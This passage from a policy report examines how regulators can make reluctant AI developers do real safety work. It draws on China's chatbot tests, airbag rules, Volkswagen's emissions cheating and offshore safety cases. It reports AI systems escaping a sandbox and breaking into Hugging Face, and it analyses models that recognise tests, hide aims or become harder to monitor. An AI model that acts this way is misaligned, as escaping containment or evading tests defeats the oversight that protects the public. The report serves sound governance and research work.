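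The state can also test the required behaviour by asking the model questions. A developer can hardly comply with rules on political refusals in form only, because the state wants the same behaviour that officials can observe. A model that gave acceptable answers to only half of the risky questions would have almost no chance of passing a fair test of 1,000 of them.

In the example of the invented firm, mandatory pre-release testing pushes the chance of catching paper compliance, *p*, close to 100%. With a €1 billion penalty, paper compliance would then cost €1,002 million on average. Real work would be cheaper unless the firm disliked the required behaviour so much that adopting it would cost another €952 million. A regulator that is almost certain to catch paper compliance therefore has little need to persuade developers that the risk is real.

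The developers may not object strongly. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud helped draft the standard. They may have taken part because they agreed with its aims or because they wanted pass marks they could meet.

CSET questions how closely Chinese companies will follow such standards while they are rushing to release new models. The studies suggest that the companies take the political requirements seriously. It is less certain that they follow requirements an official cannot check by chatting with the model, such as getting consent before training on personal information.

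### What the questions miss

None of the 31 risks involves a model escaping from a sandbox, deceiving its developer or resisting shutdown. The standard does make developers look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and guard against malicious inputs. These checks are useful, but they mainly target tampering by people. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark, under development in July 2026, that also dealt with more ordinary problems, such as data leaks and false answers.

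In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Testers could not have predicted this from the model's answers about Chinese politics.

The pass marks would be far too lenient for tests for loss of control. A chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 risky questions and still pass, which may be tolerable if most are merely embarrassing. But an agent that tried to break out of its sandbox in 100 of 1,000 tests would be unfit for release.

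A model can also learn to refuse without changing much else. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes a downloadable model from Alibaba's Qwen family that would not say what young Chinese people think of their political system. After researchers altered its refusal behavior, it gave a balanced answer using information it had already learned. A censor may be satisfied as long as a model does not share such information, but alignment work has to address how a model behaves outside tests, which is much harder to verify.

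### Borders and downloadable models

A Chinese developer can enforce a restriction on its own servers or train it into the model's weights. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 about 646 sensitive topics through the company's online service, and in some cases got only the error message "Content Exists Risk". A block on the company's servers does not affect someone who downloads the model and runs it elsewhere.

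Every copy of a model includes the restrictions in its weights. Liu and colleagues found the extra sensitivity to China even among models with public weights, so a foreign business that builds on one may pass Chinese political limits on to its customers without knowing it. But retraining can remove those limits, as it can the safeguards on Meta's open models. A regulator can require a developer to put safeguards into the version it releases, but cannot make people abroad who download the model keep them.

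In October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list, and some transfers have required advance registration since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The proposed controls do not cover foreigners' access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Their aim is to control the transfer of technology, and there is no sign that registration involves a test for dangerous behaviour.

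The rules also have a gap inside China. They apply at public launch, so they would not cover agents that escape during a developer's internal tests. Some lawyers see a similar gap in the EU's AI Act.

### Binding duties and guidance on loss of control

Chinese officials take loss of control more seriously than the chatbot test suggests. A safety framework that experts wrote under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added "preventing loss of control" as a principle. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that a third edition in September 2026 extended the framework to agents and open-source models. These frameworks are guidance that developers do not have to satisfy before launching a model, although Mills writes that the new edition "mandates"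 controls.

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines call on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and list "operational loss of control" as a risk. They are more specific than the frameworks, but they do not set a pass mark like the ones for political refusals. A separate set of ethics and safety guidelines from the same month is also non-mandatory, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

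The binding rules are more general. In October 2025 China amended its Cybersecurity Law to include provisions on safe AI development, the first in a Chinese statute, according to the legal guide Chambers and Partners. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes three further measures from July 2026, on AI ethics, agents and human-like chatbots, as a move towards more detailed rules. None of these rules is known to require developers to test models for loss of control before release.

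The courts may come closest to imposing an enforceable duty. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, a Supreme People's Court opinion makes the provider of a generative AI service liable for harm only if it was at fault. Under the official commentary, developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A developer of agents therefore has a legal reason to contain them, at least if it thinks an accident is likely.

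China is preparing safety standards that would run from development to deployment and address the risk of AI escaping human control, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports. No date is public. If the CAC made these standards a condition of filing, it could enforce them more easily than the EU can enforce its Code, because a model that failed would not reach Chinese users. But officials would have to watch what agents do over long tasks, instead of reading their answers, before a developer published the weights. The new registration for open releases would be a natural place to require such a test.

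## Reluctant firms in other industries: airbags, diesel engines and offshore oil

Chinese officials can check a chatbot for forbidden answers by asking it questions, so developers have little room to comply only on paper. Regulators in older industries have had both easier and harder tasks. American officials could crash a car to see whether its airbag worked, but Volkswagen fooled emissions testers for years with software that recognised the test. British inspectors have to judge written arguments that offshore platforms are safe, which is much closer to what AI regulators now do.

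### The long fight over airbags

In 1967 the US Department of Transportation issued Standard 208, which required seatbelts in all new cars. Few people wore them, so in 1969 the department proposed "passive restraints", which work without any action by the occupant. Carmakers could fit either airbags or belts that move into place automatically. The rule was largely performance-based, since a car had to protect test dummies in a 30 mph crash into a barrier.

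Carmakers resisted the requirement for well over a decade. In a conversation that Richard Nixon recorded in 1971, Lee Iacocca, then president of Ford, told him that shoulder belts and head restraints were a waste of money. According to the Supreme Court's 1983 opinion in the dispute, the government issued about 60 notices as it repeatedly imposed and withdrew the requirement.

| Year | What happened to the passive-restraint rule |
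|---|---|
| 1972 | The department requires passive restraints for front seats from August 1975 |
| 1976 | After a year's delay, a new Transportation Secretary suspends the rule, fearing public resistance |
| 1977 | The next Secretary restores it, with a phase-in over model years 1982 to 1984 |
| 1981 | The Reagan administration cancels it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court finds the cancellation unlawful |
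| 1984 | The department issues a new rule, with a phase-in from September 1986 |

Before the 1981 cancellation, carmakers planned to comply with the rule in form only. In 1977 the department's road-safety agency, NHTSA, expected them to put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest, and estimated that these passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981 the carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and drivers could detach most of these belts and leave them that way. NHTSA had allowed detachable belts at one manufacturer's request, after assurances that they would be just as safe. It now concluded that it could not count on the rule to raise belt use by even five percentage points, and that so small a benefit did not justify the $1 billion cost.

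Insurers sued. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have explained why it had not simply required airbags, and five also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. The majority wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" and lost, and that its choice of an ineffective belt was no reason to abandon the standard. By the same reasoning, if developers respond to an AI law with empty documents, legislators have a reason to tighten the law before they consider repealing it.

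### What carmakers did once they had to comply

The 1984 rule came after nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation, according to the Department of Justice. It let carmakers choose the device, and at first they mostly chose the cheaper one, automatic belts. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, reports that 91% of the cars with automatic protection in model year 1987 had automatic belts and only 9% had airbags. Researchers found that people had unbuckled more than 99% of the belts in 253 parked cars with one common type of automatic belt. Carmakers sold 31 million cars with automatic belts before abandoning them.

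Customers preferred airbags. In mid-1988 Chrysler, which Iacocca now ran, committed to switching to them. Carmakers put airbags for both front seats in 58% of new cars in model year 1994 and in all of them by 1997, a year before the law required it. The law had forced carmakers to offer some kind of automatic protection, but competition helped decide which kind.

The benefits were real but much smaller than officials had predicted.

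| Estimate | Reduction in deaths | Lives saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's prediction, 1974 | 32% | 9,000 |
| NHTSA's prediction, 1977 | 40% | 9,000 |
| NHTSA's prediction, 1984 | 20% | 4,570 |
| Measured from crash records | 12% (drivers) | 2,213 in 2012 |

By 2017 the annual figure had risen to 2,790, according to NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019). But by January 2009 NHTSA had also confirmed that airbags had killed 191 children in relatively low-speed crashes, including 29 infants in rear-facing seats. The official test was partly to blame, because it required airbags to stop an unbelted adult at 30 mph. An airbag that can do this must inflate with great force, which is dangerous for a child sitting close to it. In 1997 NHTSA allowed a different test that made gentler airbags easier to introduce. The risk to children had been one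 reason for the earlier delays, so opponents were partly right about airbags, whatever their motives.

The fight also led carmakers to join the campaign for state seatbelt laws, because the 1984 requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate ones. Drivers' belt use rose from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987, and front-seat use reached 86% in 2012. Kahane credits belts with more than half of the 27,621 lives that vehicle safety technology saved in 2012, far more than airbags. The carmakers' attempt to escape the airbag rule may therefore have saved more lives than airbags did.

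Some AI safety measures resemble airbags in that an inspector can check for them without asking what the chief executive believes. For example, an inspector can check whether a sandbox has an internet connection, or whether a developer has installed software to monitor its agents. But NHTSA could also measure how well airbags worked, because tens of thousands of Americans died on the roads every year, and nobody has comparable statistics on AI catastrophes. Even Iacocca accepted that car crashes kill people, whereas some AI developers doubt the risk from their systems. Car buyers could also see that an airbag was there and understand what it was for, while an AI developer's customers cannot easily tell whether it has looked for hidden aims in its models.

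### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars, unlike airbags, could detect when they were being officially tested. American rules limited such cars to 0.07 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Testers checked this by running a car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. According to the facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty, its engineers realised they could not design an engine that met the limit and would also sell well, so they wrote software that detected the test from signals such as speed, running time and the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road.

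The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, discovered the problem while trying to confirm that American diesels were cleaner than European ones. It paid West Virginia University to do the testing, and in 2013 the researchers put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them around California. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, had passed in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

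Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled its cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars, found that they still polluted too much, and refused to approve the 2016 models. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015. The company had put the cheating software in about 590,000 American cars and 11 million worldwide, and some emitted up to 40 times the limit. Researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated that the extra pollution in the United States would cause about 59 early deaths.

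In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion on buying back cars, compensating owners and reducing pollution. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges and to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, or about $7,300 for each affected car in the United States. Two employees went to prison. The company later put its total costs at more than €30 billion.

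Volkswagen's penalties were many times the €1 billion fine in the worked example, yet the threat of punishment had not stopped the fraud. The people responsible evidently thought they were very unlikely to be caught, and the fraud went undetected for about six years, until a road test funded by a grant of less than $100,000 led to its discovery. Nothing suggests that they doubted the harm from nitrogen oxides, and the company advertised its engines as "clean diesel". A firm that accepts that a danger is real can still cheat if compliance is expensive enough.

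The diesel case is a warning for AI because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A regulator that relies on a known set of questions could make the same mistake as the emissions testers. The EU added road tests for new car models in 2017. AI regulators could similarly examine how a model behaves in ordinary use, or give it realistic tasks that do not look like a test.

But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deceptive software deliberately, whereas an AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. An honest developer might therefore submit misleading results. There is also no instrument for measuring misalignment, as there is for nitrogen oxides in exhaust. Finally, anyone could rent a Jetta and test it. Outsiders can test a public chatbot in much the same way, but not a model that a developer uses only inside the company.

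### Piper Alpha and the written safety case

On 6 July 1988 a gas leak on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, caused explosions and a fire that killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve. Neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas through pipelines that fed the fire.

Piper Alpha had a written system of work permits that should have prevented the mistake, but its staff often did not follow it properly. A government inspector had visited weeks before the disaster. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found in 1990 that the official inspections were "superficial to the point of being of little use". He made 106 recommendations. The government accepted them all and moved responsibility for offshore safety from the energy department, which also promoted oil production, to the Health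 and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

Since the 1992 regulations, every offshore operator has had to write a "safety case", a documented argument that its installation is safe. In it, the operator identifies everything that could cause a major accident, estimates the risks, and explains how it controls them. HSE must accept the case before the installation can operate. It is then a criminal offence for the operator not to follow its own procedures. Independent specialists check the equipment that safety depends on.

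The operator must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". In practice it has to adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A simple version of the test is

justified spending = *f* × *q* × *L* × *t*,

where *q* is the yearly chance of an accident that the measure would prevent, *L* is the loss, *t* is the number of years, and *f* is a factor that favours safety. Take invented figures of a £200 million loss, 25 years and a factor of 10. If the chance is one in 10,000 a year, the operator should spend up to £5 million. If it is one in a million, £50,000 is enough.

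The firm's beliefs therefore still matter, because a skeptical firm will choose a low *q*. Offshore inspectors can challenge that figure with decades of records on leaks, fires and failed valves. An AI regulator has almost no such records to use when it thinks a developer has underestimated the chance of losing control of a model. Raising *f* would not help much if the developer can set *q* at one in a billion.

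### Did safety cases make platforms safer?

Britain has since had no offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but such disasters were rare before 1988 too. The gas and oil leaks that could start one are more frequent, so they are a better measure. HSE counted 61 major or significant leaks in the year to March 2009, the fewest since it took over offshore safety regulation, and 85 the next year.

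The effect of safety cases is hard to separate from the effects of other changes. Operators had started to install better shutdown valves and move pipelines soon after the disaster, and the industry estimated that its early improvements cost about £1 billion. An accepted safety case also did not guarantee good maintenance. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 installations and found serious weaknesses in many operators' maintenance of safety-critical equipment. This is good evidence that regulators should inspect platforms as well as review safety cases.

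The best-known failure of a safety case happened outside the oil industry. In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Two defence contractors and the Ministry of Defence had recently finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet that should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The main contractor had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for 30 years. He recommended shorter documents that the people who operate the equipment could understand and use.

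People at these organisations already thought they knew the answer, and that was enough to make the work a formality, whether or not they took the risk of air accidents seriously. A developer that is sure its models are harmless would begin its risk assessment in much the same frame of mind.

The oil spill plan that BP filed under American offshore rules listed walruses among the wildlife of the Gulf of Mexico, where none live, and named a scientific adviser who had been dead for years. The federal regulator had approved the plan before BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010.

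The safety-case system is the closest of these precedents to the EU's Code of Practice, since both require a company to identify its own risks and justify its decision to go ahead. But HSE can stop a platform from starting work, while developers can release an AI model without the EU's approval. Offshore operators also have more to lose from accidents. A fire can kill their workers and destroy an expensive platform, whereas most of the damage from an escaped AI agent could fall on people outside the company.

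### When firm-written plans suit a hazard

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when governments should make firms write their own safety plans. If officials can easily measure the result they want, they should usually set a performance standard. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, officials can prescribe a method. Firm-written plans make most sense when results are hard to measure and firms differ or change quickly. Frontier AI fits that description well, at least for the risk of losing control of AI systems.

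But even the right kind of rule can fail. Coglianese and Lazer divide compliance into planning and carrying out the plan. Sometimes regulators only need to require the planning. Massachusetts required companies to study how they could use fewer toxic chemicals but did not make them act on the results. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they found. Many such projects saved money, so companies had reason to carry them out once they had looked for them.

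A developer might similarly find that a better sandbox prevents expensive accidents, but it is much less likely to find that a long search for a model's hidden aims saves more than it costs. A government would therefore have to require both the search and a response to its findings. Coglianese and Lazer consider this the most demanding case for a regulator.

Requiring firms to fix the problems they find can also discourage them from looking. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a company with a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million. The search is worth $100,000 on average, so the company will search if doing so costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance of finding a problem that the law would require the company to spend $2 million fixing, the average value of searching falls to minus $100,000, and the company is better off not searching. An AI developer that must delay a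 release if it finds deception in its model has the same reason to avoid a thorough test. The law therefore has to require the search as well as the fix, and officials have to be able to tell whether the company searched properly.

The early evidence from food safety was discouraging. In the 1990s American regulators began requiring food companies to identify where contamination could occur and write plans to control it. The Food and Drug Administration could visit fish processors only once a year. On about half of those visits, the production line was not running, so inspectors could examine only the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors' plans still violated it.

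Meat plants had government inspectors on site continuously, but the inspectors had the expertise to judge only whether staff followed the plant's plan, not whether the plan was good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said reviewing all the plans could take up to five more years. The EU's AI Office has far fewer companies to supervise, but it could have the same problem if its staff can confirm that a developer ran its tests but can't judge whether the tests were useful.

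Other evidence is more favourable. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes in pollution at just over 31,000 factories, some in the 14 American states that adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s and the rest in states that did not. Factories under the planning rules cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also found strong evidence that pollution-prevention programmes can affect toxic releases.

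The comparison between states makes Bennear's result more convincing than a fall in pollution alone would be. But factories reported their own releases, so some of the improvement could reflect changes in reporting. Measuring results is even harder for AI regulators, who have no equivalent of pounds of chemicals to count. Even for pollution, Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, doubt that the benefits of management-based strategies are large or reliable enough to make them society's main approach to environmental protection.

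### Why some firms do more than the law requires

*Shades of Green* (Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton, 2003) studied what motivates companies, using pollution records and interviews from 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. Regulation had pushed all the mills to make large and expensive improvements. The remaining differences depended more on managers' attitudes and pressure from local communities than on which country's rules applied. The book calls this community pressure a "social licence", because a mill that angered its neighbours could expect protests, lawsuits and stricter rules. Fourteen mills is a small sample, but the detailed interviews make the explanation plausible.

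In 2005 the same researchers published a survey of 233 American firms about how they respond when the government penalizes another company. Only 42% could identify the major case in their industry that the researchers had in mind, but 89% remembered some penalty against another company. About 63% said they had taken some action after hearing of one. Most firms already complied for other reasons, so the researchers concluded that penalties against others mainly reminded firms to check their own procedures and reassured them that complying was not foolish.

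That is a reason to publicise penalties against AI developers, at least as a reminder to those that already do serious safety work. The effect on skeptics is less certain, because a reminder does little for a company that sees no point in safety work.

Firms may also volunteer to gain favour with regulators. More than 1,200 joined a federal programme called 33/50 and promised to cut their emissions of 17 toxic pollutants by more than the law required. Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that firms joined partly because they expected lighter scrutiny in return, and that they got it. Pollution also fell, so the promises were not worthless despite the self-interested motive. Signatories to the EU's Code may have had a similar motive. Regulators risk easing scrutiny before they know whether a company has kept its promises.

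Social pressure works best when people can notice the harm, as neighbours can when they smell a pulp mill. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton later found much less of this pressure on small trucking companies, which most people had never heard of. AI developers are famous, but much of their alignment work is out of public view. The public may punish a company after its AI agents hack a hospital, but is unlikely to notice that it has cut a test from four weeks to one.

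### Can compulsion produce conviction?

Companies sometimes come to accept a practice they were once forced to adopt. American carmakers fought airbags in the 1970s and were advertising them by 1990. They also adopted later safety improvements without being required to. NHTSA never required devices that tighten a seatbelt at the start of a crash or limit its pressure on the chest, but it published which cars had them, and they usually improved a car's official crash-test results. Both were standard for the front seats of all new cars by model year 2007. Most new cars also had shoulder belts for the middle rear seat by 2001, several years before the government required them.

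This shows that carmakers changed their conduct, but not necessarily their beliefs. Customers would now pay for safety, and companies could use it to outdo their rivals. In the worked example's terms, *v*, the value of the work to the firm, had risen. A firm with a higher *v* needs less supervision, whether its managers care about passengers or only about sales.

Drivers may have changed more deeply. In surveys from around 1980, 20% to 40% of Americans opposed wearing seatbelts. State laws then made millions of people wear them within a few years. Kahane writes that after 30 years of education about belts, more and more Americans had worn them since childhood and saw them as a basic part of riding in a car. Campaigns and police enforcement continued throughout, so the laws did not create the habit by themselves.

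Similar changes could happen at an AI company. A law may force it to hire safety researchers, who will then argue for their work from inside. Testing may get cheaper as the company builds tools and trains staff. Monitoring might also catch an agent deleting a customer's files, and even a chief executive who dismisses the risk of an AI takeover would see the value of that. Such experience is most likely to build support for sandboxes and monitoring, which prevent visible accidents. Years of searching for hidden aims in AI models might find nothing, and a skeptic would take that as proof that the search was a waste of money.

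Companies do not always come to believe in a rule after long experience with it. American emissions law was more than 30 years old when Volkswagen designed its software. The company employed many people to comply with the law, and some of them used what they knew about the tests to cheat.

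## What required safety documents promise, and what a regulator can check

AI regulators have to start with documents rather than direct measurements like the road tests that exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. This is because the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both rely on safety frameworks that developers write themselves. In one detailed assessment, the best framework of 2025 earned about a third of the available marks.

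### Scores for twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They did this for SaferAI, a non-profit that later called for firm enforcement of the AI Act. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who in the company decides and who checks). One researcher gave each criterion a mark from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and two colleagues reviewed it. A firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may" do something.

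| Company | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
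| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best mark on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The bottom row describes an imaginary company that copied the best passage on each subject from its rivals. Its score would be three times the median, so most companies could promise much more without inventing anything. That score would still be well below 100%, partly because SaferAI chose a standard from industries with decades of practice. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and discloses this in the study.

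Governance has the widest gap between the typical company and the best. Banks and airlines have long had risk officers and internal auditors, but the median mark for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. The best mark for risk analysis is lower than in any other area, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods for AI. If so, a law could require companies to appoint risk officers, but it could not require good risk analysis until someone develops those methods.

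The scores cannot show what the law has achieved, because they assess frameworks written before most of it took effect. SaferAI scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, for example, while California's duties began in January 2026. Meta's 21% is for a framework that left out loss of control and that Meta replaced in April 2026. Scoring the 2026 frameworks on the same criteria could show the law's effect, and SaferAI keeps its criteria fixed to allow such comparisons.

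### Do skeptical firms score lower?

Cohere, whose chief executive doubts talk of extinction, came last. Its framework rejected the risk of AI acting autonomously or copying itself, because studies of that risk were "limited in their methodological maturity". Meta, where Yann LeCun was still chief scientist for most of 2025, came fourth, just ahead of Google DeepMind and five points ahead of xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, has warned of catastrophe for years.

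Meta got the highest mark, 41%, for working out how a catastrophe might unfold. Its framework described scenarios such as an AI breaking into a well-protected company network without human help. But Meta got only 10% for security measures and 15% for governance. xAI had the lowest score of the 12 for reducing risks, and said almost nothing about its security beyond calling its standards "appropriate".

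A rough calculation shows that these scores are weak evidence of a difference between skeptical companies and the rest. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, whose leaders have all warned of catastrophe, average about 26%. If Meta counts as skeptical, it and Cohere, the other skeptical company, average 14.5%. Labeling two of the six companies skeptical at random would produce a gap at least this large one time in five, because three of the 15 possible pairs average 14.5% or less. Adding Mistral to the skeptical group with a score of zero, because it had published no framework, would cut that chance to three in 35, or about 9%, but it would also assume that Mistral does no safety work.

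Including the other six companies would not help much, because their leaders' views are harder to classify. Size also complicates the comparison, since Magic and Naver, which like Cohere are outside the leading group of developers, scored almost as low as Cohere. Rankings also change with the method. AI Lab Watch, which also counts evidence such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Twelve documents are too few to establish that skeptical firms write weaker frameworks, though they may well do so.

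### Promises that a company cannot break

Many frameworks are vague about promises that would be expensive to keep. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in passages about pausing development, and company executives usually make the final decision. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest for a commitment to pause, with only 50% each.

California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but if the developer wrote only "we may pause" in that framework, it complies whether or not it pauses.

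Some promises also depend on what competitors do. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than one already available might not reach it. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival built an equally dangerous model without them, but promised to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act if it did. Such clauses address a real fear of losing to careless rivals, but if every company had one, a single careless release could loosen everyone's standards.

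xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and both weakened some commitments without clearly explaining why. In February 2025 xAI had promised to let outside experts test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give them unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had set a threshold at AI that could roughly double the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. Its new version referred to "historical rates" and gave no number. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but it published a long and detailed explanation.

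All three companies have leaders who worry about catastrophe, but that worry did not prevent these retreats. Some of the changes may have been sensible. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code makes such changes easier to judge, because a signatory must attach a changelog to each new version explaining what changed and why.

The law can also require things that no company volunteered. None of the 12 frameworks promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Under the Code, a signatory, even one that doubts the risk, must give the AI Office any available reports from its outside evaluators, on terms that leave the evaluators in control of publishing their findings.

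Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's documents may not match its conduct. A company may publish less than it does, because detailed promises can create legal liability. It may also do less than it promised, as when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework had committed it to sharing test results. Companies also get credit in the study for having a threshold, even one that is far too high. OpenAI came second in the ranking, and a year later its agents broke into Hugging Face. That accident is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of safety, though one accident does not make the ranking worthless.

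### Few concrete measures against loss of control

The frameworks are weakest on measures meant to show that a highly capable model will not escape control, which is the danger skeptics doubt most. The median mark for these measures was 6%. OpenAI did best with 30%, and nine companies got 10% or less.

Even the leading companies mostly described research they hoped to finish. Anthropic promised to develop an "affirmative case" that its future models would be safe, but gave no plan. Google DeepMind said it was "actively researching approaches". OpenAI listed criteria for a successful safeguard, such as showing that a model could not carry out severely harmful tasks by itself, but set no measurable standard.

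These companies take the danger seriously and have some of the world's best researchers on the subject, so the gap comes from unfinished science rather than disbelief. A regulator who orders a skeptical company to match the best practice in its industry will therefore get a statement of research aims. The skeptical company can write one as easily as the others did, but it has much less reason to do the research.

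### Why a clean test proves little

Alignment is a tendency to act in certain ways across countless situations, and a regulator can observe only the situations that somebody thought to test. Crash and emissions tests, by contrast, measure physical quantities, such as the forces on a dummy or grams of gas.

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that an agent tries to escape its sandbox in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no attempt in *n* independent tests would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 tests. So 3,000 tests with no attempt would support the claim with 95% confidence, but only for similar tasks and if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

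As Bengio and colleagues found, models increasingly recognise tests. Let *h* be the probability, before any testing, that a model has a hidden aim, and let *d* be the chance that the tests would expose such an aim. After a clean set of tests, the probability of a hidden aim is

*h*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *hd*).

If *h* is 10% and the tests would expose a hidden aim 80% of the time (*d*), a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden aim to about 2%. If the model recognises half of the tests and behaves well in them, *d* might fall to 40%, which leaves the probability at about 6%. If it recognises them all, *d* is zero and the probability stays at 10%, however many tests the company runs.

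The formula also shows why a skeptic and a regulator can keep disagreeing about the same results. A developer who puts *h* at one in 100,000 will think the model is safe before testing and just as safe afterward. The regulator cannot use a clean result to refute that estimate, because both of them expected one.

### The company decides when to stop

A company can make its results look better without faking anything, by testing less. A model that misbehaves in 5% of trials has about a 60% chance of getting through ten trials without misbehaving, but only a 0.6% chance of getting through 100.

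Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that these choices often pass for technical facts. Signatories to the Code must justify some of their choices, but they have wide discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. In one of her examples, OpenAI tested the abilities of GPT-6 Astra and counted the model's refusal of a dangerous request as a success, assuming it could have done the task. This was a cautious choice, because counting refusals as failures would have made the model appear less dangerous on the same test.

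Her second example is more worrying. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, which makes it harder to notice when the model is planning something it should not do. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Accepting that argument means relying on the property that outsiders are least able to check. OpenAI also said it would not accept any further loss of monitoring, and regulators could usefully hold it to that promise.

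Regulators struggle to compare results even for better-understood dangers. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, developers test for biological risks with different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish its own list of the choices developers make in such testing, and require each developer to state and explain what it chose. A skeptical developer could still stop after ten trials and report that the risk was negligible, but officials would see that its competitors had run 1,000.

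### The argument against relying on behaviour

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (May 2026) argue that AI laws increasingly presume that there is evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape control. Behavioural tests show only what a model does while it is being observed. A model that hides an aim during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had the aim, so the record cannot show that the aim is absent. They accept that such tests work well for narrower questions, such as whether a model is biased or can perform a certain task.

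They want evaluators to look inside the model as well, using three kinds of evidence:

- A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts, for example, whether the model is being deceptive.
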